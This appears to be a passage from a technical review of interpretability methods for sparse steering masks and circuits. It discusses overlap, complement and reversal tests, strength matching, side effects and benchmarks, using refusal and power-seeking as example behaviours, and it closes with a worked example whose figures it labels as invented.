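Cheng and colleagues compared the dimensions that gradient pruning kept for their different steering vectors. The overlap was significantly above chance at every threshold that removed any dimensions, with p-values of roughly 10⁻¹⁰ or less between 20% and 95% sparsity. They conclude that the steering methods converge on a shared set of important dimensions.

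This conclusion may be too strong, because the pruning rule keeps any dimension with a large gradient, regardless of the vector's value in that dimension. All the gradients come from the same layer of the same model, for the same behaviour. The overlap between the sets therefore mainly shows that the gradients are similar, and some dimensions may have large gradients for any behaviour. Comparing these sets with sets chosen for an unrelated behaviour would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal.

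The agreement is much stronger further along the model. Cheng and colleagues also searched for circuits, sets of connections between components that carry the steering effect from the steered layer to the output. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. For any two kinds of vector, about 90% or more of the smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also transmitted most of the effect of another. Random circuits twice the size transmitted less than 10%.

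The vectors themselves were not very similar, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, which fits the earlier result that preference data don't determine a unique vector. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.32 with the direction that the later layers respond to, and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10. Such vectors lie mostly along different dimensions, but the part of each that affects refusal can follow the same route through the later layers. The route may be easier to identify than the dimensions where it starts.

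However, the steering methods were not fully independent. Cheng and colleagues trained the other vectors using examples in which the model did not refuse, which they produced by steering it with the subtraction vector. They also found every circuit with the same scoring method, and methods can agree because they miss the same things, as Chen and colleagues showed for redundant inputs.

When masks from different seeds overlap no more than expected by chance, the individual dimensions mean little. The masks may still be interchangeable, and training a new vector through each fixed mask can test this. If they all steer equally well, the data support a claim about how many dimensions are needed but not about which ones. Strong overlap shows that the masks are reproducible, but the same bias could have produced them all.

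A useful control is to swap the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs and repeat the search. If the search still selects a dimension, the cause is something other than the behaviour.

### The set alone and everything else alone

If M is the mediating set, steering only the dimensions in M should have the full effect, and steering only the other dimensions should have no effect. Researchers often test only the first prediction.

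The max and min examples show why both tests matter. Suppose that steering raises both activations equally from 0, and that a search has proposed the set {1}. With max(h₁, h₂), steering either dimension alone has the full effect, so the set is incomplete because it omits dimension 2. With min(h₁, h₂), steering either dimension alone has no effect, so the set must include both. With a sum, steering either dimension alone has half the effect.

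The pruning results contain a case much like the max example. On Gemma, a random half of the preference-trained vector's entries steered the model away from refusal on 78% of prompts and towards it on 99.5%, compared with 80% and 100% for the full vector. The discarded half was also random, so it would presumably have worked about as well. Each half would then pass the test of working alone, but neither could be the set of mediators, because the other half would work too.

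Cheng and colleagues ran the complement test on their circuits. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the difference in logits, C is the circuit, M here stands for the whole model and ∅ for no connections. To compute m(C), they steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit transmits the whole effect. The complements scored close to 0 at every circuit size, which they take as evidence that the circuits are complete.

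A low score for a circuit's complement doesn't by itself show that the circuit is complete. If a signal has to pass through ten connections in a row, removing any one of them stops it, so the complement would score 0 even if the circuit contained only one of the ten. The low scores show that each circuit contains something the effect requires. A complete circuit must also work alone, and only the larger ones do.

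The complement test is easy to run for a mask, by setting the entries it selects to zero in the full steering vector and steering with the rest. If the mask keeps 95% of the full vector's effect and its complement keeps 60%, the total exceeds 100%, so either the two are partly redundant or the full vector is stronger than it needs to be. Repeating the test at a lower steering strength helps distinguish these explanations.

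### Matching the strength of the edits

Removing entries from a vector shortens it by an amount that depends on which entries are removed. If a vector's entries follow a bell curve, the largest 20% hold about 65% of its squared length, so keeping only those leaves 81% of the original length. Keeping a random 20% leaves only 45% of the original length, which puts the random mask at a disadvantage whichever dimensions it contains. Cheng and colleagues' comparisons may have this problem, since they describe no rescaling.

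The simplest correction is to rescale every edit to the same length. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, scales its steering vectors to 3% of the average length of the residual stream at each layer. But edits of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts, because it is more sensitive in some directions than in others.

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of correction matters. An SAE's encoder gives one list of feature activations for a hidden vector, but a different list can rebuild the vector at least as accurately. The researchers replaced the activations of a fixed group of features related to grammatical number with those from another sentence, so that a model about to write "is" might write "are" instead.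 They made this edit once with the encoder's activations and once with refitted ones, then tested whether the two edits had the same effect at equal strength.

They defined equal strength either as equal length or as equal KL divergence, a measure of how far the edit moves the model's next-token probabilities from their unedited values. On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the two edits' effects on the gap between the answers' logits differed by 0.181 on average when the lengths matched and by 0.021 when the divergences matched. The encoder's edit switched the answer on 175 inputs. With equal lengths, the refitted edit failed to switch the answer on 11 of these and switched it on one input where the encoder's edit had not. With equal divergences, it switched the answer on the same 175 inputs.

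No correction was best in every case. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", the average gap was 0.085 when Zhang, Liu and colleagues matched total length, 0.047 when they matched divergence, and 0.012 when they matched length separately at each token position. They also stress that agreement with the encoder's edit does not mean that either edit describes the model correctly.

Another drawback of matching the divergence is that the measure includes the two answers whose probabilities are being compared, so edits that change the output by the same amount are likely to have similar effects on those answers. Leaving the two answers out of the calculation raised the average gap on the Llama inputs from 0.021 to 0.029 and lost two of the switches.

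For masks, it seems better to match the behavioural effect and compare how much each edit harms the model's other abilities. Suppose a learned mask needs α = 2 to raise the preference margin by 5, and a random mask of the same size needs α = 4. If both edits do equal harm at those strengths, the learned mask's only advantage is a stronger effect at a given α, which the random mask can match with a larger α.

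### Side effects

The refusal experiments suggest that sparse edits don't always do less damage than dense ones, even though they are expected to. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity on a large collection of general text, where lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

| Model | Unsteered | Full vector | Pruned vector (share dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.8 | 17.6 | 20.1 (84%) |
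| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.0 | 15.8 | 17.4 (84%) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.5 | 11.5 | 13.2 (88%) |

Pruning increased the damage in all three models, even though the pruned vectors were shorter and left most dimensions unchanged. This is possibly because gradient pruning keeps the dimensions to which the output is most sensitive, and these may matter for all kinds of text. The removed entries may also have offset some of the harm done by those that remained. The result covers only one behaviour and one pruning rule, so it doesn't show that sparse edits are generally more harmful, but it does show that damage has to be measured directly rather than inferred from the number of unchanged dimensions.

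In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured side effects by steering 300 SAE features in each of four models and recording each feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability is how similar a feature's effect on the logits is across contexts. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. The same count would also work for a mask over dimensions, since it measures how far an edit's effects spread beyond the layer where the edit is made.

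Duan also tried to predict stability and collateral spread without steering, using statistics such as how close other features' directions are to the feature's own. On new text, features predicted to do well were better on both properties in GPT-2 small. They were reliably better only on stability in Pythia-70M and only on collateral spread in Llama-3.1-8B, while Gemma-2-2B showed a partial benefit on collateral spread. Such predictions can shorten a list of candidates, but researchers still have to steer the remaining features and measure the effects.

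### Reversal, dose response and new prompts

Zhang proposes six measures for any sparse set of components, including off-target change. The table gives the results for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B, with at most eight attention heads chosen by Driver-OMP, Coverage-Driver or simple ranking. Each method ran with eight random seeds, using both pair-specific and averaged steering directions.

| Measure | What a set must do to pass | Result for refusal |
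|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Leave at most 40% of the requested change undone | No run passed |
| Signed reversal | When subtracted on prompts that show the target behaviour, bring the output at least twice as close to the opposite behaviour as to the target | No run passed |
| Dose response | Have an effect that rises steadily with strength | All 48 runs passed |
| Feedback control | Reach several requested levels when only the strength can change | 12 to 22 of 40 levels reached, including 10 that needed no steering |
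| Off-target preservation | Keep the average KL divergence on 32 unrelated prompts below 0.001 | 4 of 8 runs passed for Driver-OMP, none for the other methods |
| Held-out reuse | Work on prompts that played no part in the selection | No run passed (the reachability test already used such prompts) |

A steady dose response is evidently easy to achieve, because any small edit that moves the output in the right direction will have more effect when it is slightly larger, even if it never brings the output near the target. Failing this test is more informative than passing it. On science and engineering exam questions, with averaged directions, the effect rose steadily with edit strength in four of the eight seeds. It fell steadily in the other four, where a stronger edit moved the output further from the target.

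Reversal is harder to achieve, and it helps test whether the unsteered model uses the components. One subtracts the edit on prompts where the model already shows the behaviour. For power-seeking, this means subtracting the masked vector on prompts where the unsteered model accepts power. If the behaviour disappears, the edit acts on something that the model's own mechanism depends on. BiPO trains its vectors to work in both directions, so success on its training prompts would be less surprising than success on new prompts.

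A set can also pass when steering the model in one direction but fail in the other. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on Llama, nine of the subtraction vector's 3,072 entries steered the model away from refusal on 83% of the prompts in one test set, compared with 87% for the full vector. But the same nine entries steered it towards refusal on only 4.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 97% for the full vector. Someone who tested only the first direction might have concluded that these nine dimensions mediate refusal.

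The threshold for off-target change, a divergence of 0.001, is strict. Moving a probability from 50% to 52% produces about that much. For sentiment, the average divergences were between 0.006 and 0.012, comparable to moving a probability from 50% to between 55% and 58%. For the exam questions, they were between 0.11 and 0.58, and the upper end is comparable to a move from 50% to over 90%. A search that used Zhang's penalty on off-target change might do better.

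A good average can also hide bad results on individual prompts. With averaged directions, Coverage-Driver and simple ranking recovered about 94% of the average change in sentiment on new prompts, but the errors on individual prompts remained large. Suppose two prompts each need a change of 1, and an edit changes one by 1.7 and the other by 0.3. The average change is exactly right, but 70% of the error remains by Zhang's measure. Researchers should therefore report how many prompts improve, as well as the average.

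### Networks whose mediators are known

None of these tests can establish that a set is right. To check whether a search method can find the right components, researchers have to run it on a model where the answer is known. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) include one such case in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained a small network to use a known set of connections to complete sentences with the right name, then used each method to score every connection. A method's recovery score is the probability that it ranks a true connection above a false one, so guessing should give about 0.5. They also measured how closely the selected connections reproduce a model's behaviour, using ordinary models where the right connections are unknown. In the table, higher is better for recovery and lower is better for behaviour.

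| Method | Recovery of the known connections | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching with values from a second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Mask learned over all connections | 0.74 | 0.03 |

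Several methods find most of the known connections, including one that learns a mask. But exact patching, which best reproduced GPT-2's behaviour, did worse than chance at finding them, while the method that reproduced it worst, apart from random scores, was among the best. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately, so it can miss joint effects. The behaviour and recovery scores come from different networks, and only one network has a known answer, so the exact order of the methods means little. Still, these results give no reason to assume that the set that best reproduces behaviour is the most accurate.

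Another part of the benchmark is closer to a mask over dimensions. The researchers specify an intermediate variable, such as a city's continent, and look for the part of a hidden vector that carries it. They swap that part between two prompts and check whether the answer changes as it should. The table shows how often it did, averaged over layers.

| Part exchanged | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
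| The whole vector | 48% | 53% |
| Dimensions chosen by a learned mask | 66% | 68% |
| SAE features chosen by a learned mask | 64% | 64% |
| Directions learned by DAS | 75% | 75% |

The mask over dimensions isolates the variable better than exchanging everything, and at least as well as a mask over SAE features. Directions that can point anywhere do better still, which suggests that the variable isn't aligned with the model's coordinates. These masks had an advantage over CAS-BiPO's because their training used the correct answer to every exchange, so a mask learned from preference pairs alone would probably do worse.

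Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report what other teams then achieved on the benchmark. Averaging the scores of several methods improved the selected circuits, and so did discarding connections whose scores changed sign when the team resampled the training examples. The best method depended on the measure. None of the new circuit methods has a score on the network with known connections, so the improvement is in reproducing behaviour. Resampling can be applied directly to preference pairs by computing gᵢvᵢ on many random samples of the 642 pairs and dropping the dimensions whose score often changes sign.

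One team searched for intermediate variables using non-linear functions instead of DAS's linear directions, and raised the result for continents in Llama-3.1-8B from 75% to about 84%. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues warn that such functions can appear to locate variables that the model doesn't contain. A more flexible search tends to score better on tests of behaviour whether or not it is more accurate.

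A researcher can also build a test from real preference pairs by computing the gradients of all 642 pairs, choosing 40 dimensions at random, and inventing an edit that uses only those dimensions. Multiplying each pair's gradient by the edit gives the change in that pair's margin. The researcher adds some noise to these changes, fits a sparse regression such as the lasso to the gradients and the noisy changes, and checks whether it recovers the 40 dimensions. Because the gradients are real, the test has the same correlations between dimensions that make the actual problem hard. If the regression returns mostly wrong dimensions, there is little reason to trust a sparsity penalty on the same pairs.

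CAS-BiPO learns from the responses themselves, so testing it requires a model with a planted mechanism. One could train the later layers of a small model to produce a harmless behaviour only when 40 chosen dimensions of an earlier layer have high values. One could then build preference pairs for that behaviour and run the search.

Failing such tests is more informative than passing them. Researchers make a planted mechanism sparse and aligned with the coordinates, but the mechanism behind power-seeking may be neither. Ordinary training may also produce more redundancy than planting does. Most of the benchmark's tasks have a single correct answer, and each prompt comes with a fixed second prompt that defines which difference matters. An ordinary preference pair has no such second prompt.

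### The tests applied to one mask

Suppose a researcher has learned a mask of 1,092 dimensions for power-seeking at layer 15 of Llama-2-7B, with three seeds. The full vector raises the judge's rating by 0.90. The researcher rescales every edit to the same length, except when comparing damage, where the edits are matched by effect instead. All the results in this table are invented.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
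|---|---|---|
| Steer through the mask | Rating rises by 0.86 | The mask is enough for steering |
| Steer through 99 random masks | Rises of 0.30 to 0.55 | The choice of dimensions matters |
| Steer through the 1,092 largest entries | Rise of 0.84 | Learning the mask added little |
| Compare two seeds | 410 shared dimensions, 291 expected by chance | Most of the mask depends on the seed |
| Steer through everything outside the mask | Rise of 0.50 | Many effective dimensions are missing from the mask |
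| Measure perplexity at equal effect | 8.1 with the mask, 8.0 with the full vector | The mask does no less damage |
| Subtract the edit where the unsteered model seeks power | Rating falls by 0.10 | The unsteered model may hardly use these dimensions |
| Use questions from another dataset | Rise of 0.60 | Part of the effect is specific to the training pairs |
| Search for 40 planted dimensions in a small model | A mask covering 27% of the dimensions contains 28 of them, 11 expected by chance | The method can find mediators, but misses some |

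The researcher can say that this mask steers the model and that its dimensions do so better than random ones. Calling all 1,092 of them mediators would be wrong, because a second seed replaces more than 60% of them and the remaining dimensions still produce over half of the effect.

The dimensions that recur across masks are more promising. If 190 appear in all three, when about 78 would by chance, the researcher can run the same tests on those 190. They would be a much stronger candidate set if editing them alone kept most of the effect, editing only the other 3,906 kept little of it, and subtracting the edit made the unsteered model clearly less power-seeking.
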